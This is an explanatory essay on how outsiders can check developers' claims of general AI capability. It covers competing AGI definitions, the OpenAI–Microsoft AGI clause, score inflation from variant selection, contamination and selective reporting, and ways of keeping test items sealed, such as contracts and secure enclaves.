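# External checks on claims of general AI capability: sealed test banks, independent reproduction and adversarial audit

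## What a claim of general AI capability says, and who can check it

A generality claim is a claim that an AI system performs well over a wide, open range of tasks, including kinds of task that nobody built or trained it for. The best-known example is the claim that a system has reached artificial general intelligence (AGI). The term refers to machine intelligence about as broad as a human's, but researchers and companies disagree on its exact meaning. Developers, the companies and laboratories that build the systems, usually support such claims with benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with rules for scoring the answers. Each task, together with its scoring rule, is called an item.

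A claim that a system scored 90% on a benchmark is about its results on a fixed list of items, and anyone who has the system, the items and the settings can check whether it is true. A claim that the system is generally capable covers tasks that are on no list, many of which nobody has thought of yet. The score can be evidence for the general claim, much as a driving test is evidence of how someone will drive on roads the examiner never chose. But a person can accept the score and still doubt the general claim without contradiction, so the claimant needs a reason to think that the tested tasks are representative of the untested ones.

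### The parts of a generality claim

Aguilera Briones (2026) points out in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that a claim such as "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" leaves at least three things open: which humans, which tasks, and what conditions of access and effort. It also leaves open what counts as "the system".

During a test, a model runs inside a harness, the software that sets its prompts, memory, tools and number of attempts. Changing the harness can change a score as much as changing the model. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports a recent case in which the same OpenAI model scored 62.7% on one benchmark under a standard harness and 99.9% under another that let it keep its reasoning from one move to the next. A score therefore measures the model together with its harness, and a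 claim that names only the model is incomplete.

The range of tasks needs to be defined before the results come in. A developer that defines it afterwards can include only the tasks on which its system succeeded. The conditions include the time and money allowed for each task, and whether a person may step in to correct mistakes. The threshold for success varies greatly depending on whether the comparison is with the median adult, a well-educated adult or an expert in the field. A claim of "human-level" performance rests on a guess unless somebody has measured a human baseline by testing people on the same items under the same conditions.

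### Three definitions of AGI

Definitions of AGI fill in these parts differently, and a checker who adopts one of them takes on a particular programme of measurement.

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". To test a system against this definition, a checker would have to list occupations, decide whether "most" refers to jobs, hours or wages, and compare the system with people who do those jobs, at a stated quality, cost and level of supervision. The charter specifies none of this. It also leaves unclear whether the system must have taken over the work or only be able to do it, and Aguilera Briones notes that this ability is hard to establish without deploying the system. OpenAI's GDPval benchmark, which covers tasks from 44 occupations, is a partial step towards such a test. But Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed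 the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* observes that its one-shot tasks fall short of whole jobs held over months.

One can defend the charter's definition on the grounds that the effect on work is a large part of why people care about AGI. The objection is that economic value is not a cognitive property, so a system may displace workers because it is cheap and easy to run at scale, without matching the way they think.

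Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, leave the economy out. For them an AGI matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in both the breadth and the depth of cognitive ability. They take their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human cognition that psychologists derived from more than a century of data on how people perform across many kinds of mental test. The list has ten entries:

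- general knowledge
- reading and writing
- mathematics
- on-the-spot reasoning
- working memory
- storage of new long-term memories
- retrieval from long-term memory
- visual processing
- auditory processing
- speed

Each of the ten abilities counts for 10% of an "AGI score", and 100% means AGI. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5 had full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories. A system with full marks on the other nine abilities and zero for memory storage would score 90% and look close to AGI, even though it might be unable to retain anything it learned on the job. A checker therefore has to report all ten results along with the total.

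Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks rather than provide a dataset, so that anyone can assess a system by hand with the best tests available at the time. This keeps the definition from becoming outdated when a single benchmark does, but two checkers may pick different tests and reach different scores. Aguilera Briones raises the more basic concern that psychologists validated these tests on people, and a test that isolates working memory in a person may measure something else in a machine.

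François Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill at tasks it was not prepared for, rather than how well it performs. By this definition, a general system would pick up new skills as efficiently as a person does. The definition underlies the ARC-AGI benchmarks of the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation. In ARC-AGI-3, the newest of these, an agent enters a game-like environment without instructions and has to work out both the rules and the goal. Human testers solve essentially all of the environments.

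A checker who follows Chollet has to count how much practice the system needs, in moves or examples, and compare that with people who meet the same task for the first time. The checker must also establish that the task is new to the system, which is difficult because outsiders usually don't know what went into the training. The practical solution is to write tasks and keep them unpublished. Critics say that this approach may measure skill at one family of puzzles. Its defenders reply that the puzzles are varied and easy for people, so a failure still exposes a real gap. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, ARC Prize itself holds that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI, because closed, deterministic puzzles do not capture the open-endedness of the real world.

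### One claim, several verdicts

If these definitions were three ways of estimating one quantity, better evidence would eventually bring them together. Aguilera Briones argues that they measure three different quantities. His framework, DAF-AGI, rates definitions rather than systems. It has five criteria, each with the grades low, partial and high:

- whether competent parties could turn the definition into a test and agree on the outcome
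- whether it requires breadth
- whether it states what part autonomy plays
- whether it specifies a standard of comparison
- whether its meaning holds steady over time

OpenAI's charter gets "partial" on all five criteria. The definitions by Chollet and by Hendrycks and colleagues each get "high" on three and "partial" on autonomy and stability. Aguilera Briones declines to add up the grades. He separately audits each definition's governance, recording who wrote it, who gains from a verdict, who certifies success, whether anyone can appeal, and who may change the rule.

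He then uses the competing definitions to assess the claim that current systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The wording is his own reconstruction of an argument common between 2023 and 2025, and he judges the claim on evidence from 2024 and 2025.

| Definition of AGI | Verdict on the claim | Ground |
|---|---|---|
| Better than humans at cognitive tasks | Can pass | Only if the judge accepts the chosen tasks as broad enough |
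| OpenAI's charter | Undecided | No evidence that the systems replace labour broadly |
| Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI", a scale of depth and breadth | "Emerging", the first rung | Below the "Competent" level, which comes closest to the usual meaning of AGI |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Fails | Severe deficits in long-term memory |
| Chollet | Fails | The best entry in a 2025 contest solved 24% of a private set of puzzles |

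The first and fourth rows matter most, because both can compare the system with a well-educated adult. The first definition requires the system to beat that adult on a selection of tasks, while the fourth requires it to match the adult across the whole range of abilities. Someone who argues from the first definition but speaks as though the system satisfied the fourth is relying on a test it did not pass.

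A defender of the claim can fairly reply that the stricter definitions set the bar in the wrong place, and that a system that does most of the work educated adults are paid to do should not have to solve contrived puzzles as well. Aguilera Briones does not try to refute this. He classifies it as an argument about which definition should govern, and asks that people make it openly and declare their interest in the result. That seems right. It also means that a checker can do careful work and still have no verdict to report, unless the developer commits to a definition beforehand.

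He chose the definitions, wrote the criteria and did the scoring alone, and he says no independent rater has yet repeated the exercise. The last row is also out of date, since Business Standard reports 2026 scores far higher than 24%, on a newer ARC benchmark. Neither limitation affects the main result, which depends on what the definitions require and would hold even if the grades changed.

### What only outsiders can supply

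A developer can do a good deal to make its claim checkable by committing to a definition, naming the model and the harness, and publishing the conditions. The result is still internal, meaning that the developer chose the test, ran it or decided what to publish. However honest the developer is, only people outside the project can meet some of the conditions for accepting a generality claim. These conditions are external blockers, and three of them matter most.

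The first is a test on sealed items, which outside evaluators keep from the developer and the system until the system is final and the test runs. Sealing guards against contamination, the presence of test items or close copies of them in the system's training material, which can turn a test of ability into a test of recall. A sealed test therefore adds evidence about tasks the developer could not prepare for. In independent reproduction, people who do not rely on the claimant run the test again. This helps show whether the result depends on the developer's choice of harness or scoring, which the developer may never have reported. An adversarial audit is an outside examination that looks for evidence that the claim is false. It examines areas where the benchmarks have no items, so it bears most directly on the untested tasks.

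### The OpenAI–Microsoft clause

The best-known attempt to have outsiders decide whether AGI had been achieved came from a commercial contract. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI said that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" and make Microsoft its preferred partner for selling them. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the arrangement through the companies' public statements. Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI, so someone had to decide when that had happened. By Aguilera Briones's account, which rests on press reports and the companies' later disclosures, the initial decision lay with OpenAI, which had a great deal to gain from the answer.

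The charter's wording was too loose for such a clause. In December 2024 the news site The Information reported, from documents that OpenAI had given to investors, that an undisclosed 2023 agreement set a financial test. AGI would count as achieved only once OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in all. Checking this would require a forecast as well as a look at the accounts, because the reported wording concerned the ability to generate profit. The test is also a poor measure of generality, since a narrow but very popular product might pass it and a broadly capable system that sold at a loss would fail.

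Outsiders gained a role in October 2025, when OpenAI (2025) announced that once it declared AGI, "an independent expert panel" would verify the declaration. OpenAI's revenue-sharing agreement with Microsoft would run until the panel verified AGI, and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end at that point or in 2030, whichever came first. A panel of this kind could block a premature declaration, but it had no announced power to start a review itself, so OpenAI controlled whether and when one took place. The announcement also gave no criteria and named no members. *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless*, published by The Decoder a week later, criticized both omissions. In February 2026 the two companies jointly stated that their contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it had not changed.

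Two months later the clause lost most of its purpose. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership*, published on 27 April 2026, Microsoft's license to OpenAI's models and products runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison's own reading of that phrase is that the clause is dead. Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) reports that no independent panel remains. Aguilera Briones holds that the public documents do not settle whether the panel keeps any function. Later remarks by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, favour Willison and Exame. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, he spoke of an "AGI era". Asked about a formal declaration, he said that the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger,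 according to a report quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026).

It is not known whether the companies ever appointed anyone to the panel. The October 2025 announcement named nobody, and neither Willison's timeline nor Aguilera Briones's account of the contract mentions an appointment. The companies may have chosen members privately in the six months between the two agreements, but there is no public sign that a panel met or examined a system.

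## Why a developer's own results are not enough

Without a panel to examine a system, the public usually has to judge a claim of generality by the developer's own benchmark scores. Even honestly reported scores can be too high because of what the system saw during training and which version, test conditions and results the developer chose.

### Choosing the best of many variants

A developer typically ends a project with several candidate versions of its system, which differ in their final training or settings. It tests them and releases the one that scores highest. This is a sensible way to choose a product, but the highest of several scores reflects luck as well as ability, so it is a poor measure of the product.

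Suppose a developer tests 27 variants of a system on 500 items, and each variant would get 70% of answers right on an endless supply of similar items. Each variant's score will vary around 70% with a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500), or about 2 percentage points. If the chance errors are independent across variants, the highest of the 27 scores will on average be about two standard errors above the true value, at 74%. A developer that reports the highest score will then report about 74% for a system whose true accuracy is 70%, even if it recorded every answer correctly and treated every variant alike. On 500 new items, that variant would most likely score around 70%.

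In practice the excess is smaller, because all the variants are tested on the same items. An easy batch of items raises every score, and similar models tend to get the same questions wrong. These shared effects don't change the gaps between variants. If the scores of any two variants have correlation ρ, the expected excess is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.75 cuts the 4 points to 2. Longer tests also reduce the excess, but halving it takes four times as many items.

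Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated the size of this effect on real leaderboards with a method that allows for shared items. They repeatedly drew a random sample of a benchmark's tasks, ranked all the models on that sample, and measured how far the winner's score on the sample exceeded the same model's score on the full set. After rescaling, the average excess estimates how much of the top score is due to luck. On SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 software-engineering tasks and results for 173 models, two models tied for the lead at 79.2%, a score estimated to be about 0.9 points too high. Across 14 benchmarks, the estimates ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points.

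An error of 0.9 points matters a good deal for claims to have set a record, though it would hardly matter to someone who wants to know whether a system can program at all. The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. Xu and colleagues studied selection among entries from many developers, but luck affects the result in the same way when one developer selects among its own, as in the example above. They also note that keeping test questions private does not solve the problem, because it comes from sampling noise and not from anyone having seen the questions.

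The error grows when a developer repeatedly uses a small set of items to select the best version. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) examines automated procedures that propose new instructions for a model, keep those that score best on a set of items, and repeat. After 19 rounds, improvement on the selection items exceeded improvement on 300 held-out items by 10.8 points for the smallest selection sets and 1.8 points for the largest.

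The best-documented case of selection among private variants comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors type a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models, and vote for the better one. The site uses the votes to score each model. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that the site let some developers test many unreleased variants and publish the score of only one. In comparisons they collected between January and March 2025, they counted 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4, 10 from Google, and none from academic laboratories.

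To see how much scores could differ by chance, researchers entered two identical copies of a model on a model-ranking site without telling the site they were identical. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different late-stage variants of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* discloses that several of its authors work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena, which operates the site, disputed much of the paper's analysis. It pointed out that the margins of error of the two identical copies overlap, so the difference between them is ordinary noise. It also objected that a simulation in which private testing added as much as 100 points used an arbitrarily chosen spread of scores. It estimated that 50 private tests with 3,000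 votes add about 11 points, and that the advantage fades as new votes arrive. Where a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, LMArena promised to mark the score as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes had come in.

The objection to the simulation is fair. Singh and colleagues also report its result inconsistently, as about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. The point about overlapping margins is true but doesn't help the defence much, because developers can exploit ordinary noise. If chance can rank two copies of one model four places apart, a developer who sees both scores can keep the higher one.

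LMArena also answered that it publishes only the score of the model a developer releases. Willison found this disappointing, since a developer can still try dozens of variants and release only the one with the highest score. Over time, new votes correct the part of that score that came from luck. A fixed benchmark has no such correction, so any luck in the score announced at launch remains.

### Test items in the training data

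Developers train large language models on enormous quantities of text from the web, where most well-known benchmarks are available. They can therefore contaminate a model with test questions without intending to or noticing.

Some of the earlier evidence came from new tests written to match old ones. In 2024 researchers wrote GSM1k, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems in the style of the popular public benchmark GSM8K, and tested many models on both. According to the summary in *CleanScore* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026), accuracy fell by up to 8% on the new problems for some families of models and barely changed for others. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, also cites sharp drops for DeepSeek models and GPT-4o on programming problems published after the models' release or training cutoff dates. These drops suggest contamination but do not establish it, because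 the new problems may have been harder.

Experimenters can remove that doubt by adding the test items to the training data themselves. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained dozens of small models from scratch on text containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of the test problems from MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics. Models trained on 10 copies or fewer did little better than models trained on none. At around 100 copies, accuracy rose sharply. The gain disappeared when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers in them, so the models had memorised solutions without learning any mathematics they could apply to the altered versions.

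This experiment is not a reliable guide to how many copies would be safe in a commercial system. Its largest model had only 344 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Larger models in the experiment benefited more from the same number of copies, but additional training on fresh text reduced the benefit. Commercial systems are far larger and also train on far more text, so these two effects would push in opposite directions.

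Contamination late in training can have a strong effect even in smaller amounts. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter model trained on three repetitions of six complete benchmarks, along with 10,000 clean examples. It averaged 53.3% on those benchmarks, compared with 42.5% for a version trained on 15,000 clean examples and 61.2% for one trained on 1.2 million clean examples. A high score therefore does not prove contamination, since better training can produce an even higher one.

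Recent evidence also counts against assuming contamination. Opoku and Banahene audited five open models, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, on 200 items from GSM8K and 200 from ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions unrelated to the ARC-AGI puzzles. They prepared two new versions of each item, with the same facts and answer but different wording. A model that had memorised the published wording should do better on the original than on the new versions.

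Rewording can make a question slightly harder or easier, so they also wrote a control bank of questions that had never been public and measured the score gap that rewording alone produced. Before testing the models, they registered a rule that they would claim scores were inflated only if the gap on the benchmark was distinguishable from zero and remained so after they allowed for the control gap and for some mismatch between the two sets of questions.

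None of the ten model-benchmark pairs met the rule. The estimated advantages of the published wording ranged from −2.5 to +4.5 points, and all were compatible with zero. Reruns with longer answers and a different way of scoring the science questions led to the same conclusion.

The paper then used simulations to measure how much its own audit could miss. With a planted advantage of 10 points, the registered rule flagged the model in only 5% of audits on GSM8K and 11% on ARC-Challenge. Even with 20 points, it did so in only roughly six audits out of ten. The rule almost never flags a clean model, but the same strictness makes it miss many contaminated ones.

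In a further experiment, Opoku and Banahene deliberately trained four models on 100 GSM8K items and compared the results with items they had held back. Accuracy rose by about 25 points on the leaked wording and by about 19 points on rewordings the models had never seen. Comparing original and reworded items would therefore detect only the 6-point difference. One of the four models scored higher on the reworded items than on the originals, although the leak had raised its accuracy by 18 points.

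This seems to contradict the finding of Schaeffer and colleagues that rewording eliminated the gain. The most likely explanation is that their models were very small and had almost no mathematical ability, whereas Opoku and Banahene leaked items to models that could already do arithmetic and could connect a remembered answer with a differently worded question. Neither study establishes how contamination affects the largest systems. The registered audit gives a reason not to claim that the five models it covered were contaminated, but it is weak evidence that they were uncontaminated and no evidence about other models. Outsiders can neither assume nor rule out contamination in a commercial system whose training data are secret.

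### Choosing the conditions and what to publish

Even with a single model variant and clean test items, a developer has to choose a harness, a limit on answer length and a scoring rule. Several choices are usually defensible. A team that tries a few of these settings and keeps the one that works best is again selecting for a high score.

Readers seldom learn how much of this went on. *In Benchmarks We Trust ... Or Not?* (Gevers, De Marez and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 20.7% of 212 papers controlled prompts and output settings well enough to compare models fairly. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) found that many developers' reports on chemical and biological capabilities give some basic information about how the developer drew out the system's performance, but concludes that readers may need more detail to judge whether the results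 come close to what the system can do.

In 2023, Google's Gemini paper reported a score of 71.8% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, with five worked examples in the prompt. *GardenBench* (2026) reports that outside researchers measured 65.22% on nominally the same test. The gap is larger than many of the leads that developers announce, although it does not by itself show which score is right.

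Developers also choose how to compare their models with rivals. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Only 8 of the reports reran the rival models under one common setup, while 22 copied some or all of the rivals' scores from other reports. When scores are copied, a difference of a few points may come from the models or from how different teams tested them. Eight of the 40 reports included a third-party evaluation.

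The developer then decides which results to publish. If a system is exactly as good as its rival on each of 20 benchmarks, chance will put it ahead on about ten. A table of only those ten would show it winning on every benchmark, and every entry would be accurate. Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025) warn in *Benchmarking is Broken* that developers can create "an illusion of across-the-board prowess" by showing only the tasks on which their models do well.

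According to *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), Meta's former chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, said in an interview that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. Using different models undermines a claim of generality more than an inflated score does. A general system must itself perform well across many tasks, and a table of results from several specialised variants can look broad even though no single variant is.

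### How much a good report should count

The argument against accepting internal results as a substitute for outside checks has four premises.

1. A report supports a claim only so far as the report would be unlikely if the claim were false.
2. Selection, contamination, and the choice of conditions and results all make a good report more likely for a system that does not deserve one.
3. How much more likely depends on facts that the developer holds, such as the number of variants it tried, the contents of its training data and the results it left out.
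4. A reader who cannot check those facts has no good ground for assuming that the effect is small.

A developer's good internal result therefore deserves less weight than an equally good one from a test whose design rules out these sources of error.

A good report is stronger evidence for a claim when an undeserving system is less likely to receive one. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a claim is true after a report equal the odds before it, multiplied by the chance of the report if the claim is true and divided by its chance if the claim is false. Suppose a reader initially gives a claim a 10% probability, and a system that deserves the claim has a 95% chance of a good report. Of 1,000 such claims, 100 are true and produce 95 good reports. If an undeserving system has a 30% chance of a good report, the 900 false claims produce another 270, so only 26% of the 365 good reports are for true claims.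 If that chance is 3%, the false claims produce 27 good reports, and the share for true claims rises to 78%.

| Chance of a good report if the claim is false | Probability of the claim after a good report |
|---|---|
| 95% | 10% |
| 30% | 26% |
| 10% | 51% |
| 3% | 78% |

These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the true rates for generality claims. The reports in all four rows could be identical. The rows differ in the process behind the report, which readers of a launch announcement mostly cannot see. In the top row, a good report is equally likely whether or not the claim is true, so it should not change a reader's confidence in the claim.

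When a developer publishes results on many benchmarks, the tenth adds much less evidence than the first because the scores share sources of error. The scores in a launch table come from the same training data, the same team and the same decision about what to print, and a fault in any of these can raise many scores together. If the errors were independent, many good scores would be strong evidence, since a dozen flukes in a row are not credible. Three independent good reports, each with a 30% chance of arising from a system that lacks the claimed capability, would together raise the probability that the system has it to 78%, as much as one report with a 3% chance.

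The fourth premise is the most debatable, because a developer has a reputation to lose and a record on which readers can judge it. If its earlier internal results held up, it has earned some trust in the next one. But that record consists of earlier results that outsiders checked, so it extends the value of outside checks and cannot replace them. It also becomes less informative when the stakes rise or the claim is of a new kind, and both conditions apply to a claim to have reached AGI.

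By the same reasoning, a developer that reports a serious failure of its own system is usually credible, because it has little reason to invent one. Doubts about a developer's own results therefore apply mainly to the favorable ones.

### Expertise and internal safeguards

Developers can object that they know best how to get full performance from their systems, and that outsiders who use the wrong settings will underrate them. An audit by Opoku and Banahene supports this objection. In their first run, they limited answers to 320 tokens, the word fragments that language models produce. The model Qwen2.5-7B scored 71% on GSM8K because it often reached the limit before finishing its answer. With a limit of 768 tokens and a scoring rule that recognised its usual answer format, it scored 93%, close to its developer's published figure, which had been more accurate than the audit's first result.

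Outside tools can also be faulty. Schaeffer and colleagues found that a widely used testing program, EleutherAI's LM Evaluation Harness, marked only about 70% of the MATH benchmark's own reference solutions as correct. They helped the program's developers fix the error in 2025.

Expertise of this kind raises the chance that a capable system gets a good report, but it doesn't lower the chance that an undeserving system gets one, which is what matters in the example. If perfect settings raised a capable system's chance from 95% to 100% while an undeserving system's chance stayed at 30%, the probability of the claim after a good report would rise from 26% to 27%. If a clumsy outside test passed deserving systems only 60% of the time but undeserving ones only 3% of the time, a pass would raise the probability to 69%.

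A failure on a test run with poorly chosen settings would be much weaker evidence, and the developer would be right to object to it. An evaluator who finds that a system falls short should first check that the settings were not to blame. The developer can help by recommending settings in advance, which the evaluator can adopt while keeping control of the test items and the run.

The other main objection is that developers can reduce the errors themselves. They can, and the simplest remedy for selection works very well. A separate internal team keeps a set of items that nobody uses to choose among variants, and tests only the winner on it. In the example with 27 variants, the winner's expected score on those items is 70%, without the 4-point excess. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* found that even a small separate set is useful. When the procedure selected on only 16 items,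 a check on 64 untouched items estimated the improvement more accurately than the procedure's own figure from selecting on 64 items.

An outsider cannot confirm that a developer's held-out test set stayed untouched, that nothing from it entered the training data, or that the published score was the first one obtained rather than the best of several. Repeated use can also make even a well-guarded set a less reliable test.

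Pre-registration prevents a developer from choosing conditions and results after the test. The developer commits publicly beforehand to the items, the settings, the threshold for success and the results it will publish. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* similarly recommends that, in ChemBio evaluation, developers announce beforehand what evidence would indicate a substantial rise in risk.

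The CleanScore study shows how registering a study plan helps readers. When one of its experiments failed to plant any contamination, Opoku and Banahene reported the failure at length. They then ran a corrected version, although their registration had ruled out further studies, and told readers they could discount it. Without the registration, outsiders would not have known there was a reason to do so. But a registration proves only when a team filed its plan, not that the team hadn't already run the test privately and written the plan around the result.

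Published logs with the full prompts and answers let other people rescore the answers and spot technical faults. Opoku and Banahene noticed from saved outputs how many answers their length limit had cut short. Logs help less with the problems in this section, because they cover only the runs that the developer chose to release and don't show what the system was trained on. Publishing them also makes the test items public, which spoils those items for testing later systems.

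Together these measures could greatly reduce the chance of an undeserved good report, perhaps from 30% to 3%, but a reader may not be sure that they worked. Someone who is 80% confident that the chance is now 3%, and otherwise leaves it at 30%, should use the weighted average of 8.4%. The probability of the claim after a good report is then 56%, compared with 78% for a reader with no doubts. This is still more than double the probability without the safeguards, but a modest doubt about them has removed much of the gain.

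An outsider cannot confirm that there were no other variants, leaked items or earlier runs. The developer can testify to this, but documents it chooses itself cannot prove it. Wohnig and colleagues therefore want evaluations that are "robust by construction rather than reliant on courtesy or goodwill". Letting an outsider write the questions is not enough, because if the evaluator sends them to a system on the developer's own servers, the developer receives them too. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) point out in *Double Blind Evals* that even with contracts and promises not to log the items, the evaluator must still trust the developer to keep them out of later training.

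## How test items are kept secret while a model is being tested

To test a model, the model and the test items must be on the same computer, so either the developer or the evaluator has to reveal something it would rather keep secret. Developers of commercial systems usually keep the model on their own servers and let outsiders use it through an API, an interface that takes a prompt from another program and returns the model's answer. An evaluator who uses the API therefore sends the test items to the developer. Alternatively, the developer can give the evaluator the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, which are among the developer's most valuable assets.

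Storing test items on a developer's servers mostly puts later tests at risk. If the developer finishes a model before it is tested on new items, those items cannot have shaped its training, even if the servers store all of them. But the stored items can enter the next model's training data, and an evaluator who reuses them may then be testing recall. Evaluators therefore either try to prevent storage so that they can reuse the items, or accept it and use each item only once.

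### Contracts

ARC Prize sends unpublished ARC-AGI tasks to developers' servers and relies mainly on agreements to protect them. Its testing policy divides the tasks into three sets.

| Set | Who can see the tasks | What the set is for |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | Research, development and practice |
| Semi-private | ARC Prize, and the companies whose servers receive the tasks during a test | Official scores for leading models |
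| Private | A very small number of trusted parties | The private leaderboard of ARC Prize's competition |

ARC Prize requires every company that receives semi-private tasks to sign a zero-data-retention agreement, which forbids the company to store them. It also keeps web search off during tests, because a model's search queries could expose parts of a task online. If ARC Prize finds that a company has targeted the test sets, it can remove the company's results, publicly declare them invalid, and bar the company from future tests.

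The policy acknowledges "the possibility of limited leakage over time", which is why the set is called semi-private. As a second defence, ARC Prize releases a new version of the benchmark about once a year, so that the important scores come from new tasks, which have had less exposure than older ones. It also compares scores on the public and semi-private sets for signs that the semi-private set has leaked.

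ARC Prize limits which companies it trusts with its tasks by testing a commercial API only if the API earns more than $10 million a month. It reasons that a company with many paying customers is under pressure to build models that work well beyond one benchmark. Smaller teams can submit open-source programs. ARC Prize staff check the code for anything that would record the tasks or send them to an unknown service, then replace the public tasks with semi-private ones and run the program themselves. These programs may still call commercial APIs, so the tasks can reach the same companies.

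The main weakness of a contract is that the evaluator cannot see a breach. If an engineer keeps a log file too long, everything looks normal from outside, and the penalties apply only if somebody finds out. Even so, Trask and colleagues acknowledge that such agreements have long kept outside evaluators' test prompts confidential.

The risk also grows with every test. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, compares AI benchmarks with the SAT, the American college admission test. SAT takers remember only a little of the test, whereas an API call delivers the full text of an item every time. If each test independently had a 2% chance of leaving a stored copy somewhere, the chance of at least one copy after 20 tests would be 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. The 2% is illustrative, since nobody outside the companies can measure the real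 rate.

### Running the model on the evaluator's machines

Some developers publish their models' weights, which lets an evaluator download a model and test it on a computer the developer cannot access. The test items then stay secret as long as the evaluator's own security holds. The developer also cannot update the evaluator's copy, so the evaluator knows the model stays the same throughout the test.

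Publishing a model's weights lets evaluators keep test items on their own machines, but only if they run the model there. Large models need expensive hardware, so evaluators often rent access from a company that hosts them. ARC Prize does this for open models whose creators offer no API. The tasks then go to the host's servers, and the evaluator again depends on a contract to keep them secret.

This arrangement is rarely available for the systems behind the most ambitious generality claims, because their developers don't publish the weights. Evaluators sometimes receive weights for safety research that requires looking inside a model, but Trask and colleagues know of no case in which a developer gave an outside evaluator an unencrypted copy of a leading model just to keep a benchmark secret. Developers have good reason to refuse, because a thief who copied the weights from an evaluator's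 computer would have the whole product, including any dangerous abilities.

### Secure enclaves

Testers can run a model on the test items inside a secure enclave, which neither the model's developer nor the owner of the items can inspect. An enclave is a protected part of a processor that encrypts everything it holds in memory. The chip creates the encryption key when the enclave starts and destroys it when the enclave stops. Even the company that owns the computer cannot read the memory.

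Trask and colleagues, a group from Google, the evaluation institute AVERI, the industry consortium MLCommons, the software group OpenMined and Singapore's AI Safety Institute, used enclaves to build what they call a double-blind evaluation. The developer never sees the items and the evaluator never sees the weights. The procedure has six steps:

1. One party rents the computer and starts the enclave. This gives it the power to switch the enclave off, but no other privilege.
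2. As each layer of software loads, the enclave computes its hash, a short fingerprint of a file that changes if anyone alters the file. The chip signs the hashes with a secret key that its manufacturer built in. The signed report is called an attestation, and the manufacturer's certificates let anyone confirm that it came from a genuine chip.
3. Each party compares the hashes with those of the software it expects to find. This requires reproducible builds, which means that anyone who compiles the published source code gets an identical file with an identical hash. Without them, the attestation would prove that some fixed software was running but not what that software did.
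4. If the hashes match, the developer uploads the weights and the evaluator uploads the items, each through an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave. Both also upload the code they want to run.
5. Each party reviews the other's code. Either may black out confidential passages, provided an automatic check confirms that those passages use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave.
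6. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the code, releases the agreed results and shuts down. In the basic design, the evaluator receives only aggregate scores.

An earlier trial in 2024, with the UK's AI Safety Institute and the developer Anthropic, tested the approach on GPT-2, an old model, and five rows of a biology dataset. It did not show whether organisations would entrust real secrets to such a system. In the 2026 pilot, Google DeepMind supplied a proprietary model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. AVERI tested it on reserve prompts that no model had ever processed, taken from MLCommons's safety benchmark, AILuminate. The prompts covered hazards such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. AVERI's staff decrypted the model's answers and judged these themselves, so in this case more than aggregate scores left the enclave. Singapore's institute ran a second test with its own private prompts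 about content harmful in Singapore. Both were safety tests, but the same procedure would work for tests of general ability.

Trask and colleagues report that an enclave adds less than 5% to the computing needed. They took this figure from a 2023 article by NVIDIA, which makes the graphics chip they used, and did not measure it in the pilot. In their experience, legal agreements and code review are now bigger obstacles than computing.

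Even if every step works, both parties have to trust the chip's manufacturer. Someone who obtained the manufacturer's secret keys could forge attestations. The lowest layers of software inside the processor are also closed, so outsiders cannot rebuild them. The protection therefore depends on the manufacturer and the cloud company not working together to spy on the enclave's users.

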